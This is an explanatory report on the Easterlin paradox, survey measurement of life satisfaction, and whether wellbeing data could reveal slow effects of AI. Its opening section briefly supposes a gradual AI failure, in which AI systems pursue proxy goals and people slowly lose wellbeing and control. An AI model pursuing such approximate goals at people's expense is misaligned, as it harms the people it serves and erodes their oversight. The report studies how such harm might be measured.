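# Rising aspirations and the Easterlin paradox: whether wellbeing data can reveal slow gains or harms from AI

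## What do wellbeing surveys measure, and why ask them about AI?

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own report of how their life is going or how they feel. Statistical offices and polling firms collect these reports in surveys, usually as a number from 0 to 10, and economists average the numbers to compare people, countries and years. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and over 80% did so every year.

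Surveys of this kind seem well suited to testing how artificial intelligence (AI) changes ordinary lives. AI could affect work, friendships, health and free time all at once, and people can weigh these effects together when they give a single overall rating. The OECD likewise argues that wellbeing data in general are good at capturing the combined effect of events in several parts of life, and can reveal discontent that GDP or life expectancy would miss.

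The test would matter most if the change were slow. In a gradual AI failure, people slowly lose wellbeing or control as AI systems pursue goals that only approximate what people want. Each year would look much like the one before but a little worse, without any single catastrophe.

People adjust to both gains and losses. A household that doubles its income may soon regard its new standard of living as ordinary, and one that loses income may come to expect less. Psychologists call this drift back towards the old level of satisfaction the hedonic treadmill. It is one possible explanation for the Easterlin paradox, named after the American economist Richard Easterlin. The paradox is the claim that richer people and countries are happier at any one time, but long-run growth in income does not go with long-run growth in happiness. Economists still dispute whether the claim is true and, if so,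 why. If it is true, average happiness can stay flat through very large changes in how people live, so flat survey results during the spread of AI would be hard to interpret.

### The questions people answer

Most official surveys lead with life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words the question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD recommends this question to statistical offices that have room for only one on wellbeing. The phrase "these days" is meant to elicit a considered judgement rather than the respondent's current mood. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) follows Easterlin in using "happiness" for this kind of overall evaluation, and this report does the same.

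In the Cantril ladder, a variant of the same idea, respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report, published annually from Oxford, ranks countries by happiness using this question alone.

Other questions cover feelings over a short, specific period. In the OECD's version, people rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, from "not at all" to "all of the time". Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using these questions with fewer than 2,000 respondents. Another question measures sense of purpose by having people rate how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. OECD reviewers found that fewer countries measure this.

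The World Happiness Report favors overall life ratings over measures of emotion because emotions mostly reflect the day's events, while life ratings reflect lasting circumstances and differ more between countries. That seems a fair reason to use life ratings for detecting slow change, but people need a standard to rate their lives against, and that standard may change. Recalling how much of yesterday they spent worrying probably depends less on a standard, though surely to some extent.

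The image of the ladder also affects the answers. In 2022 psychologists gave 690 British adults either the usual ladder question or the same question without the ladder, then asked them to write down what the top and bottom of the scale meant to them. Of the words people used for the top of the ladder, 17.3% came from standard word lists for power and money. Without the ladder the share was 6 percentage points lower. In a separate sample, recruited a month later, the question also left out any mention of bottom and top, and the share was 10.3 points lower. People who saw the ladder also preferred a lower step, 8.39 on average against 8.87 without the ladder. Fewer than a third of them chose the top, even though it is defined as the best possible life for them.

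These effects are modest. Most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, all the participants lived in Britain, and none of them answered the plain life satisfaction question. Still, O'Connor infers that the ladder may be more sensitive to power and wealth than life satisfaction is, which could strengthen the long-run link between GDP and happiness in ladder data. If AI made people richer and lonelier, ladder scores might therefore reflect the added wealth more than the loneliness.

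### Who collects the answers, and how they become an average

O'Connor names the European and World Values Surveys, the Gallup World Poll and the Eurobarometer as the main sources for testing the paradox. Our World in Data's *Happiness and Life Satisfaction* adds the General Social Survey, which has the longest run for the United States. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks its own four questions, about life satisfaction, purpose, and happiness and anxiety the previous day.

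| Survey | Where | Since | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States, about 1,500 people a round | 1972 | Happiness in general |
| Eurobarometer | European Union countries | Early 1970s | Life satisfaction, in words ("very satisfied", "fairly satisfied") |
| European and World Values Surveys | Almost 100 countries, few at the start | 1981 | Life satisfaction; happiness, in words |
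| Gallup World Poll | More than 140 countries, about 1,000 people in most of them each year | 2005 | Cantril ladder; yesterday's emotions |
| Annual Population Survey | United Kingdom | 2011 | The four ONS questions, each from 0 to 10 |

Analysts calculate a national figure by taking the mean of the scores, weighting respondents so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age and sex. The OECD recommends the mean over the median because, on a scale with only eleven possible answers, the median can stay at the same whole number even as people's answers change. It also recommends that statistical offices publish the share of people who score 4 or lower, since an average can hide growth in that group.

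Averaging wellbeing scores means assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, and that one person's 7 means roughly what another's does. Plant (2024) argues in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* that this assumption is close enough to the truth for most purposes. His argument depends on the difference between noise and bias. Some people answer 7 when 6 would be right and others answer 5, but these errors cancel out in a large random sample. If everyone's answers were too high by the same amount, the average would be too high however large the sample.

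Both kinds of error matter for slow change, and noise can hide it for years. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) report in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* that individual ladder scores in high-income countries have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 1.9. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, that gives a margin of error of about 0.12 points either way, and about 0.17 for the difference between two such surveys. If a country's average score fell by 0.02 points a year, researchers comparing only the first and last surveys would need eight or nine years to distinguish the fall from chance. With 5,000 respondents, the OECD's ideal sample size, they would need about four. The World Happiness Report reduces the noise by pooling three years of answers, but this also blurs any change within those years.

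The British series shows how a change in survey method can bias results. People give higher scores by telephone than face to face, and the share of interviews done by telephone rose from 54.1% in the year to March 2020 to 99.8% the following year because of the pandemic. This pushed the average up while much else was changing. ONS later paused its annual estimates for the year to March 2024 because of problems with response rates and weighting. A slow effect of AI would be hard to detect in this series because it has a break in 2020 and a gap just after chatbots reached the public.

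### From a person's circumstances to a national score

Several steps lie between a change in someone's life and a change in the national average. First come the person's circumstances: income, health, work, company, safety. The person judges these against standards, such as what they had before, what others have, or what they think possible. Where the standard is an income or a way of living, economists call it the aspiration level. The judgement produces latent satisfaction, which is how satisfied the person is, as distinct from the number they report. Then the person turns the feeling into a number, and the survey team averages the numbers. Written compactly:

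- latent satisfaction = *g*(circumstances, standards)
- reported score = *f*(latent satisfaction), a whole number from 0 to 10
- national average = weighted mean of the reported scores

A real change in how well lives go can leave the average score unchanged. This report calls that masking, and it can happen at any of these steps. In people's circumstances, a gain in income may come with a loss of something else, such as clean air or trust between neighbours. Standards may rise or fall along with circumstances, because people adapt to what they have or because the people they compare themselves with have moved too. In the second case, relative income matters, meaning a person's income compared with that of the people they measure themselves against. At the reporting step, there may be rescaling, a change over time in the latent satisfaction that a given score stands for.

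Averaging can also hide a change in one group. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, compare ladder scores from 2006–2010 with scores from 2023–2025. Under-25s became happier in 85 of 136 countries, but in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand their scores fell by an average of 0.86 points, a very large drop on this scale. If under-25s make up about a sixth of respondents, that drop lowers the national average by only about 0.14 points, barely more than the margin of error of a single survey of 1,000 people.

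What a flat average means depends on the step at which a change disappears. If standards rise as fast as incomes, people feel no more satisfied than before, and the average correctly reflects how they feel. Any argument that their lives have improved must then rest on something other than satisfaction, such as health or freedom. If people are instead rescaling their answers, they do feel better or worse, but the average fails to show it.

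### Three comparisons that are easy to run together

"Richer is happier" can be a claim about people within one country in the same year, about different countries in the same year, or about one country as it grows over decades. Oparina and colleagues regard the first two relationships as fairly uncontroversial and the third as still open. Our World in Data is more optimistic about the third, holding that most countries with sustained growth have become happier. The three answers can differ without contradiction, as an invented example shows. Two countries, A and B, have two inhabitants each, and everyone's income doubles over thirty years (incomes are in thousands of dollars, after inflation).

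| | Income, year 1 | Score, year 1 | Income, year 30 | Score, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, poorer person | 10 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| A, richer person | 20 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| **A, average** | **15** | **4.5** | **30** | **4.5** |
| B, poorer person | 40 | 6 | 80 | 6 |
| B, richer person | 80 | 7 | 160 | 7 |
| **B, average** | **60** | **6.5** | **120** | **6.5** |

In either year, the richer person in each country is a point happier than the poorer one, and country B is two points happier than country A. The scores don't change over time, although everyone's pay doubles. An income of 20 therefore goes with a score of 5 in year 1 but 4 in year 30. One rule that fits every row is that the score equals 4 plus the number of times a reference income must double to reach the person's own income. The reference income is 10 in year 1 and 20 in year 30, so it has grown as fast as everyone's pay.

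The arithmetic does not show what the reference income represents. It could be an aspiration level that rose with prosperity. But the table would look the same if people felt much better in year 30 and had become stricter about what deserves a 7, or if growth had brought costs that cancelled its benefits.

The third comparison is the relevant one for AI, because the question is whether a whole society is doing better or worse than it used to. Comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else in a single year would not answer it, because if AI raised or lowered everyone's standards together, the gap between the two groups could stay the same. If the table is read in reverse, from year 30 to year 1, everyone loses half their income and no score changes.

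## Have people become happier as their countries grew richer?

In the invented table, everyone's income doubled over thirty years and nobody's score changed. Economists have been testing since 1974 whether the same happens in real countries. The two sides use many of the same surveys, and their estimates differ less than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree mainly about which years and countries to include and how large an effect must be to matter.

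### How the claim changed after 1974

Easterlin's article "Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?" (1974) made all three comparisons described above, as the Replication Index blog post *Nations' Well-Being and Wealth* (2021) notes. For the comparison over time, he had data only for the United States from 1946 to 1970. O'Connor recounts that American happiness rose for some years and then declined. Easterlin saw "little indication of any net trend up or down" over the whole period.

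In 1995 Easterlin added other rich countries, and he used Japan from 1958 to 1987 to test whether growth raises happiness more in a country that starts out poor. Around 2010 he and several co-authors added less developed and formerly communist countries. They also distinguished short-run changes in happiness from the long-run trend, which the original article had not done. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, but the paradox concerns the trend once those ups and downs average out. Easterlin therefore wanted at least ten years of data, and preferably enough to cover a full business cycle.

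In its modern form, Easterlin's claim is that a country's long-run growth in income does not predict how much happier its people become (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2022).

Critics see this history as a retreat. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, write that Easterlin first denied that rich nations were happier than poor ones, then denied that growth raised a nation's happiness, and finally defended only the long-run version. O'Connor agrees that the original version did not distinguish short-run from long-run changes, but argues that Easterlin cared about the long run from the beginning. The claim clearly got narrower, but I don't think that counts against it much, since the long run is what matters for whether a society is improving. It does mean that only decades of data can refute the claim.

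The modern version of the paradox would still hold even if happiness rose in every country, provided that it rose no more in fast-growing countries than in slow-growing ones.

### How to test it

Easterlin and O'Connor test the claim in three steps:

1. For each country, fit a straight line through its average happiness scores over the years. The slope of that line is the country's happiness trend, in points per year.
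2. For the same years, calculate the average annual growth of GDP per person, after inflation.
3. Treat each country as one dot, with its growth rate on the horizontal axis and its happiness trend on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the dots.

The last step amounts to estimating

happiness trend = *a* + *b* × growth rate

where *b* is the extra happiness per year that goes with one extra percentage point of annual growth, and *a* is a trend that countries share whatever their growth. If faster growth makes people happier, *b* should be positive. If the paradox holds, it should be close to zero.

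Testing whether growth raises happiness requires comparing countries. Almost every economy grows over thirty years, so a rise in happiness in any one country could be wrongly attributed to growth when the cause was something else, such as a new health service. Long series are also needed, because short-run changes can be mistaken for a long-run relationship. American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–2009 and improved as the economy recovered, so data from the recovery alone would show income and happiness rising together.

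Easterlin and O'Connor used two sources. The World and European Values Surveys provided 12 to 39 years of life satisfaction scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 67 countries. The Gallup World Poll provided 12 to 15 years of ladder scores for 123 countries. In their main analysis they excluded some formerly communist countries, for reasons explained below, which left 54 countries from the first source and 96 from the second.

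The estimate of *b* was 0.001 in the Values Surveys and 0.002 in the Gallup data, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. A country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point and kept it there would need 1,000 years to gain one point of happiness by the first estimate, or 500 by the second. The largest slope in any of their analyses was 0.01, which gives 100 years. It comes from the formerly communist countries in the Gallup data, the group whose data they trust least for this purpose, so they treat it as the strongest effect anyone could claim for growth.

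The average trends for each group of countries in the Values Surveys show where the difficulty lies:

| Group | Countries | GDP growth per year | Life satisfaction, points per year | Average length of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 23 | 2.3% | 0.002 | 31 years |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2% | 0.024 | 24 years |
| Formerly communist, data include the economic collapse | 10 | 2.9% | 0.036 | 29 years |
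| Formerly communist, data cover only the recovery | 13 | 5.1% | 0.092 | 22 years |

The less developed countries grew almost twice as fast as the developed ones and also gained more happiness, roughly 0.6 points over the years covered by each group's data, compared with less than 0.1. Within the less developed group, however, the countries that grew faster did not gain more happiness than those that grew slowly, so Easterlin and O'Connor conclude that something other than growth raised happiness across the group. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven think it is a mistake to give each group its own baseline, because doing so may remove part of the effect being tested for. They have a point, although if growth were the cause, it is a little odd that the effect should appear between the groups and not within them.

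Across countries in a single year, happiness rises steeply with income among poor countries and levels off among rich ones. This supports the common view that growth makes poor countries happier even if the paradox holds for rich ones, but O'Connor argues that countries do not follow this pattern as they develop. By his figures, Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell. India's happiness stagnated during rapid growth, and Brazil more than doubled its GDP with only a modest gain in happiness. Across the 71 less developed countries in the Gallup data, the link between growth and happiness was even weaker than in the developed countries, and neither link was statistically significant.

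### The case that growth does raise happiness

The best-known challenge to the paradox came from the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who published a reassessment in 2008 and extended it with Daniel Sacks. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers 2010; published as a book chapter in 2012) measures how strongly happiness rises with income in each of the three comparisons.

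They found that a given percentage difference in income goes with roughly the same difference in wellbeing whether they compared people in one country or whole countries. If people cared only about how their income compared with that of others around them, making an entire country richer would not make it happier, and rich countries would be no happier than poor ones. Since rich countries are happier, and by about as much as the differences between individuals would predict, income itself seems to matter. They also found that, over time, happiness tended to grow more in countries whose economies grew more.

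Easterlin and O'Connor reply that rich countries may be happier for reasons that are correlated with wealth but not caused by it. The countries of north-western Europe were the first to industrialise and also the first to build institutions such as unemployment protection and public safety nets. Other countries adopted the technology and the policies later. In that case, happiness would be higher where GDP is higher without depending on it. Easterlin made a similar argument about life expectancy, which is higher in rich countries today. He attributes its rise to the spread of sanitation and medical knowledge, not to growth. This interpretation of history is plausible, but the cross-country comparison cannot show whether it is right.

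Their objection to the evidence over time is more specific. Sacks and colleagues used the first four rounds of the World Values Survey although a fifth was available, which left most countries with only about a decade of data. They also cut Eurobarometer series of thirty years or more, available for some countries, into ten-year pieces. Both choices bring the periods studied closer to the length of a business cycle, over which everyone agrees that income and happiness move together. Even so, the positive Eurobarometer result was not statistically significant.

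The Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has argued with Easterlin since 1991, and the objection about short series applies less to his recent work. *The Easterlin Illusion* (Veenhoven and Vergunst, 2014) uses 199 series from 67 nations, each at least ten years long. The correlation between a nation's economic growth and its gain in happiness was 0.21. Each percentage point of growth went with a rise of 0.00335 points a year on a scale from 0 to 10, so a country growing at 5% a year would gain a full point in 60 years.

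Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven repeated the exercise with stricter requirements, using only series that spanned at least 20 years and had at least 10 separate readings. That left 118 series from 48 nations, with an average length of 36 years. The correlation rose to 0.28, and the slope was almost the same, at 0.0035. Happiness rose in 67 of the series and fell in 25. Because the economy had grown over all of these periods, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven take this as evidence against the paradox.

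The count does not bear on the modern claim because, as noted earlier, happiness can rise alongside GDP without rising because of it. The correlation does bear on it, since it uses longer series than Easterlin and O'Connor required and compares fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones. Its main weakness is that one country can appear several times, with a separate series for each survey question, so 118 series carry less information than 118 countries would. The results reportedly pass the usual test of statistical significance, but repeated entries for the same country can make a result look more certain than it is.

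A third line of evidence puts less weight on growth alone. Oparina and colleagues used Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. They found that among individuals, other things equal, doubling income goes with about 0.3 more points on the ladder. *Does becoming richer make people happier*, IZA World of Labor's summary of the research, adds that the figure is similar in rich and poor countries. The raw link between countries is stronger, at about 0.4 points per doubling.

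They then controlled for social conditions such as health and whether people have others to rely on. In rich countries, income no longer had a significant effect on happiness, either between countries or over time. In low-income countries, it raised happiness in both comparisons, whether or not they controlled for social conditions. Results for middle-income countries were mixed.

This seems to contradict what Easterlin and O'Connor found for less developed countries, but their 71 countries include many that Oparina and colleagues would classify as middle-income, where the result was unclear. O'Connor also objects that Oparina and colleagues' study follows yearly scores over a decade without separating out each country's long-run trend, so he thinks it still picks up short-run movements. The decade began in 2009, in the middle of a worldwide recession, so for many countries it was a single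 long recovery.

If growth pays for hospitals and pensions, then holding health and social support fixed leaves out some of what growth achieved. The result for rich countries could therefore mean that money has no effect on happiness there, or that it helps only when it is spent on things like health.

### Which years and which countries count

The answer depends heavily on the length of the series. Easterlin and O'Connor normally required at least 12 years of data per country. When they lowered the minimum to 10 years in the Gallup data, they found a significant positive link between growth and happiness, even without the formerly communist countries. They see this as confirmation of their view, because a shorter series should pick up more of the business cycle. The economists Bartolini and Sarracino had found the same pattern in 2014: the link weakened as they lengthened the period and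 was no longer significant once the period reached about 15 years.

A sceptic could argue that a conclusion that changes when the cut-off moves by two years is fragile, particularly since no series in the Gallup data is longer than 15 years. But Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven find a positive link over 20 years and more, which the business cycle alone does not easily explain.

The largest disagreement is about the formerly communist countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Their economies collapsed when communism ended, mostly in the early 1990s, and then recovered over many years. Besides income, people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare, and families came under strain.

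Happiness surveys began at different times in the formerly communist countries. Russia's data start in 1981 and show life satisfaction falling with the collapse and then rising again, though the 1981 survey covered only one region, Tambov, which was meant to represent the whole country. Slovenia's surveys started after the collapse and show only the later rise, so we cannot tell from them whether growth made Slovenians happier than they were before or only returned them to their earlier level.

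Easterlin and O'Connor excluded 13 countries like Slovenia from their main test, which greatly changes the result. According to Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, the longer 2020 version of the study gives a statistically significant slope of 0.005 for all 67 countries, but 0.001 without the 13. They call the exclusion questionable "to say the least", because they see countries that grew very quickly from a low point as a natural experiment that provides the strongest evidence.

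The exclusion seems right to me if the question is whether growth adds happiness beyond recovery, since data from a recovery cannot show that. Easterlin and O'Connor also point out that among the 13 countries, faster growth did not bring a faster recovery in happiness. That is weaker support than it sounds, because an estimate from 13 countries is so imprecise that a moderate positive effect could easily go undetected.

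Veenhoven's data provide only a partial check, because they include just three of these countries, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Leaving out these three reduced the correlation between growth and happiness to 0.18. Recoveries therefore probably explain some but not all of the positive link that critics find.

Changes in the surveys cause a smaller problem. In some rounds of the Values Surveys, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their finances just before asking about life as a whole, which can affect the second answer. The labels at the ends of the scale also changed. Easterlin and O'Connor adjusted for both and found that the adjustments made little difference, and their critics agree.

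Question wording matters more in Veenhoven's work. To get long series, he and his co-authors combine questions they regard as equivalent and convert answers from different scales to a common 0 to 10 scale. When Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven used only series with an identical question throughout (27 series from 22 nations), the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Part of the drop may be chance, because the sample was much smaller.

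Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven also found that economic growth had a weaker link with answers to the Cantril ladder than with answers to questions about happiness or life satisfaction, although one would expect the opposite if the ladder brings wealth and power to mind. In the series with identical wording, the link with the ladder was slightly negative. They suggest that rating one's life against the best possible one invites comparison with other people, whose incomes have also risen.

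### How small is too small?

The two sides' estimates are closer together than one would think from reading their arguments. In *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, Clark and Senik (2010) already saw the dispute as being about whether the correlation is "too small to matter".

One way to judge this is to work out the change in happiness that each slope implies for a doubling of income. An extra percentage point of growth doubles income, relative to what it would have been, in about 70 years, so the implied change is the slope multiplied by 70. The results can be compared with Oparina and colleagues' figure for individuals, 0.3 points.

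| Estimate | Slope per percentage point of growth | Years to gain one point, at one extra point of growth | Gain from doubling income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Values Surveys, 54 countries | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup, 96 countries | 0.002 | 500 | 0.14 |
| Veenhoven and Vergunst, 67 nations | 0.00335 | 300 | 0.23 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, 48 nations | 0.0035 | 290 | 0.24 |
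| Easterlin and O'Connor's 2020 version, all 67 countries | 0.005 | 200 | 0.35 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup, formerly communist countries | 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 |

The last column helps put the 100 years in context. One extra percentage point of annual growth for a century makes a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so by the upper estimate, people gain a full point when their income rises 2.7-fold. That is a larger effect than the one between richer and poorer individuals in the same country. The gain takes a hundred years because one extra percentage point of growth raises income slowly.

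The charity Founders Pledge similarly argues in *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* that the two smallest slopes, though they look negligible, should be compared with the effect that other research on income and happiness predicts. By that standard, Veenhoven's estimates are close to the effect predicted from differences between individuals, and Easterlin and O'Connor's are a quarter to a half of it.

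The slope of 0.001 in the Values Surveys has a standard error of about 0.002, so the data are compatible with a slope anywhere from roughly −0.003 to 0.005. For a doubling of income, that range runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.35, which includes both zero and the 0.3 points that differences between individuals would predict. The Gallup estimate is even less precise. Easterlin and O'Connor correctly report that they found no significant relationship, but their data cannot rule out an effect of the size that critics say exists.

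Veenhoven and his co-authors argue that testing for statistical significance makes no sense here, because the countries are not a random sample, and that one should simply describe the relationship found in them. That would be reasonable if each country's trend were exact. But the trends are based on surveys with sampling error, and they cover decades in which wars, reforms and recessions also affected happiness, so some measure of uncertainty seems necessary.

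Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven also overstate the size of their effect. They write that at the average growth rate of 2.2% a year, happiness would rise by a point in 25 years. Their own slope gives 0.0077 points a year, so a one-point rise would take about 130 years.

The two sides agree more than they acknowledge. A correlation of 0.28 means that differences in growth account for about 8% of the differences in happiness trends between countries, and Veenhoven and Vergunst's 0.21 means about 4%. Even if the critics are right, GDP growth explains little of why happiness rises in one country and falls in another.

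### When growth does harm as well as good

Most of the debate about why the effect is so weak has concerned the standards by which people judge their lives. These may rise with people's own incomes, as their aspirations grow, or with the incomes of others. But even if standards stayed the same, the net gain could be small because growth may make lives better in some ways and worse in others.

O'Connor mentions several harms that researchers have proposed, including urban congestion, pollution and declining food quality (Easterlin and Angelescu), and an ageing population and falling social capital, meaning the trust and ties between people (Bartolini and colleagues). In China in the 1990s, for example, GDP per person rose dramatically, but employment collapsed, the social safety net broke down and happiness fell. Happiness began to rise after the government adopted policies to restore jobs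 and benefits.

Bartolini, Sarracino and others go further, arguing that harm partly drives growth, which they call defensive growth. People who can no longer rely on neighbours or clean surroundings buy private substitutes, and work more to pay for them. This spending adds to GDP, and the growth does more damage, which leads to more spending. For example, parents who stop letting their children play in the street because of traffic might pay for supervised activities and a second car. This raises GDP and adds to the traffic, but it replaces play that used to be free. O'Connor cites some recent evidence that growth reduces social trust in countries with high income inequality, and that inequality, distrust and pollution go with higher consumption in affluent economies. This evidence is new, and such correlations do not show that the whole cycle exists.

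If harms are cancelling the gains from growth, happiness should rise with growth in countries that avoid those harms. O'Connor describes two studies that fit this prediction. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow (2017) studied 46 countries from 1981 to 2012 and found that life satisfaction was more likely to rise with growth where income inequality was stable or falling, and where social capital held steady or improved. Oishi and Kesebir (2015) found that growth does not improve happiness when income inequality rises.

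The result about trust is more informative than the results about inequality. If people's standards simply rose as fast as their incomes, it is hard to see why growth would raise happiness more in places where people continue to trust one another. The results about inequality are ambiguous because several explanations predict them. When inequality rises, most of the extra income may go to people at the top, so the typical household hardly gets richer even though GDP per person rises. Everyone else also falls further behind the people they may compare themselves with. Neither explanation involves growth itself doing harm.

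If harms had offset the gains from growth, people might be richer but lonelier, or richer but breathing worse air, and they would be correctly reporting that their lives were no better on balance. The flat average would hide the separate changes, but a government could find them by measuring trust, health and pollution directly. Those measurements would be much less informative if happiness had stayed flat because people were judging their lives by higher standards.

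O'Connor thinks each mechanism plausibly plays some part. Oparina and colleagues found that happiness in rich countries was associated with health and social support, and not with income by itself, which fits the work on trust.

### Lasting rises and falls

Easterlin and O'Connor found that happiness rose over the long run in most of the countries they studied, so the paradox does not mean that average happiness always returns to where it was. In the 13 countries with data only from the recovery, life satisfaction rose by about two points in 22 years. For now there is plenty of room for further gains, although some critics say that a scale ending at 10 leaves no room for happiness to keep growing with GDP. In the 2020 World Happiness Report, no country reached an average of 8, and more than 50 were nearer to the bottom of the ladder than the top.

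Happiness in Japan was fairly stable in the 1980s, while the economy boomed, and began to improve in the 1990s and 2000s, when growth was slow. A study of that period attributes the improvement to a larger social safety net. Easterlin similarly thought that, in general, full employment and safety nets make countries happier and growth by itself does not. He also thought that people adapt less to family life and health than to income, so gains in happiness from family life and health should last longer. The evidence for safety nets comes largely from comparing countries, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence about growth.

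In Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's data, happiness rose most in Russia, Romania and Spain. It declined in Venezuela, Brazil and Paraguay, and hardly changed in India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. The researchers see no clear pattern separating these groups and think each country's own circumstances mostly explain the differences.

Their list also conflicts with O'Connor's in places. He reports a modest rise for Brazil and a positive slope for South Africa, where apartheid ended during the same years. For China, they find a slight increase, while Easterlin and O'Connor describe happiness there as flat or declining between 1990 and 2018. The researchers used different surveys and starting years. Happiness in China first fell and then rose, so the starting year can determine whether the trend is up or down. Survey data therefore sometimes leave it uncertain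 whether a country has become happier over thirty years. In the United States, people may also now use the scale differently, which the economists Prati and Senik have tried to correct for.

Average happiness can also stay flat while the spread of answers changes. Clark, Flèche and Senik (2012), in *The Great Happiness Moderation*, looked at countries whose incomes had grown over the previous forty years. In most of them, especially the developed ones, fewer people reported very low or very high happiness, while the average stayed about the same. Rising income inequality weakened this narrowing. If the change in answers reflects a change in people's lives, growth reduced misery even in countries where average happiness did not rise.

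## Do aspirations rise as fast as incomes?

In *Will Raising the Incomes of All Increase the Happiness of All*, Easterlin (1995) explained the paradox by arguing that the material norms by which people judge their lives rise in the same proportion as their society's income, so growth leaves them no more satisfied than before.

It matters whether norms rise "in the same proportion" as income. If they rose only half as fast, growth would still make people happier, just more slowly. Researchers estimate that rising aspirations cancel anywhere from about 40% to all of the happiness gained from higher income.

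### Easterlin's account

Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, set out the theory in full, starting from American data. In the 1994 General Social Survey, 44% of people in the highest income group called themselves very happy, compared with 16% in the lowest. But when he followed groups of Americans born in the same decade for up to 24 years, their average happiness stayed level, although their incomes rose substantially until they retired. (The surveys drew a new sample each year, so he was following birth cohorts and not the same individuals.)

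In Easterlin's theory, satisfaction rises with income and falls with the aspiration level. Young adults start out with similar aspirations whatever their background, because they mix at school and see the same films and advertisements. Those who earn more can afford more of what everyone wants, so they are happier. As people's incomes rise, their aspirations rise in proportion and cancel the benefit. Better-educated people get bigger raises, but their aspirations also grow more, so their lead in happiness stays the same.

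Easterlin compares this to an experiment in which people toss rings at a peg and choose how far away to stand. As they get better, they tend to move further back.

The economist Reinhard Selten's "aspiration adaptation theory" sounds like Easterlin's but is a different theory, about how people make decisions.

### Why the past looks worse and the future better

Easterlin also wanted to explain a second puzzle. In the early 1960s the psychologist Hadley Cantril surveyed people in 14 countries, including India, Nigeria, Poland and the United States. He asked them where they stood on his ladder now, where they had stood five years earlier and where they expected to stand five years later. The average differences, in steps of the ladder, were:

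| Age | Present minus past | Future minus present |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 30–49 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 and over | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 65 and over (four observations only) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Almost everywhere, people thought their lives had improved and would improve further. The same question appeared in 36 American surveys between 1959 and 1985. In every survey, people on average expected to be happier in future, and with three small exceptions they thought they had been worse off in the past. If they had been right about the past, the average score for the present should have risen over those 26 years, but it stayed constant.

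Easterlin argues that people judge their past, present and future lives by the aspirations they have today. Someone who remembers a smaller flat and a lower salary imagines living that way with today's wants, and forgets that they wanted less at the time. When they imagine earning a higher salary in the future, they don't allow for how much more they will want by then.

Rising aspirations would also explain why people pursue higher incomes that won't make them happier. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, the satisfaction someone expects when making a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction they actually get. A worker takes a better-paid job because it looks better by her current standards, but her standards will have risen by the time she has settled in.

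The direct evidence that people project their current wants in this way is fairly thin. Easterlin cites a study in which people whose political views had changed tended to say they had always held their current ones. He also cites small experiments in which people's predictions of how their tastes would change correlated little or not at all with the actual changes. None of this research is about income. Prati and Senik (2026) offer a different explanation in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, that people remember correctly how satisfied they were but express it on the stricter scale they use today.

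### A model with numbers

A small model makes it easier to see what rising aspirations would do to survey results. Let *c* stand for a person's circumstances, *a* for their aspiration level in the same units, and *h* for the happiness they report:

*h* = 5 + (*c* − *a*)

A person who has exactly what they aspire to reports 5. Each year, their aspirations close a share λ of the gap between *c* and *a*:

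*a* next year = *a* this year + λ × (*c* this year − *a* this year)

Now suppose that circumstances improve by a steady amount *g* every year. The improvement widens the gap by *g*, while aspirations narrow it by λ times its current size. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, which is when *g* = λ × gap, so

gap = *g* / λ

In an invented example with λ = 0.4, two societies both start with circumstances and aspirations of 10. In one, circumstances improve by 0.2 a year, so the gap between circumstances and aspirations settles at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the score at 5.5. In the other, circumstances worsen by 0.2 a year, and the score settles at 4.5.

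| Year | Improving: *c* | Improving: *a* | Improving: score | Declining: *c* | Declining: *a* | Declining: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
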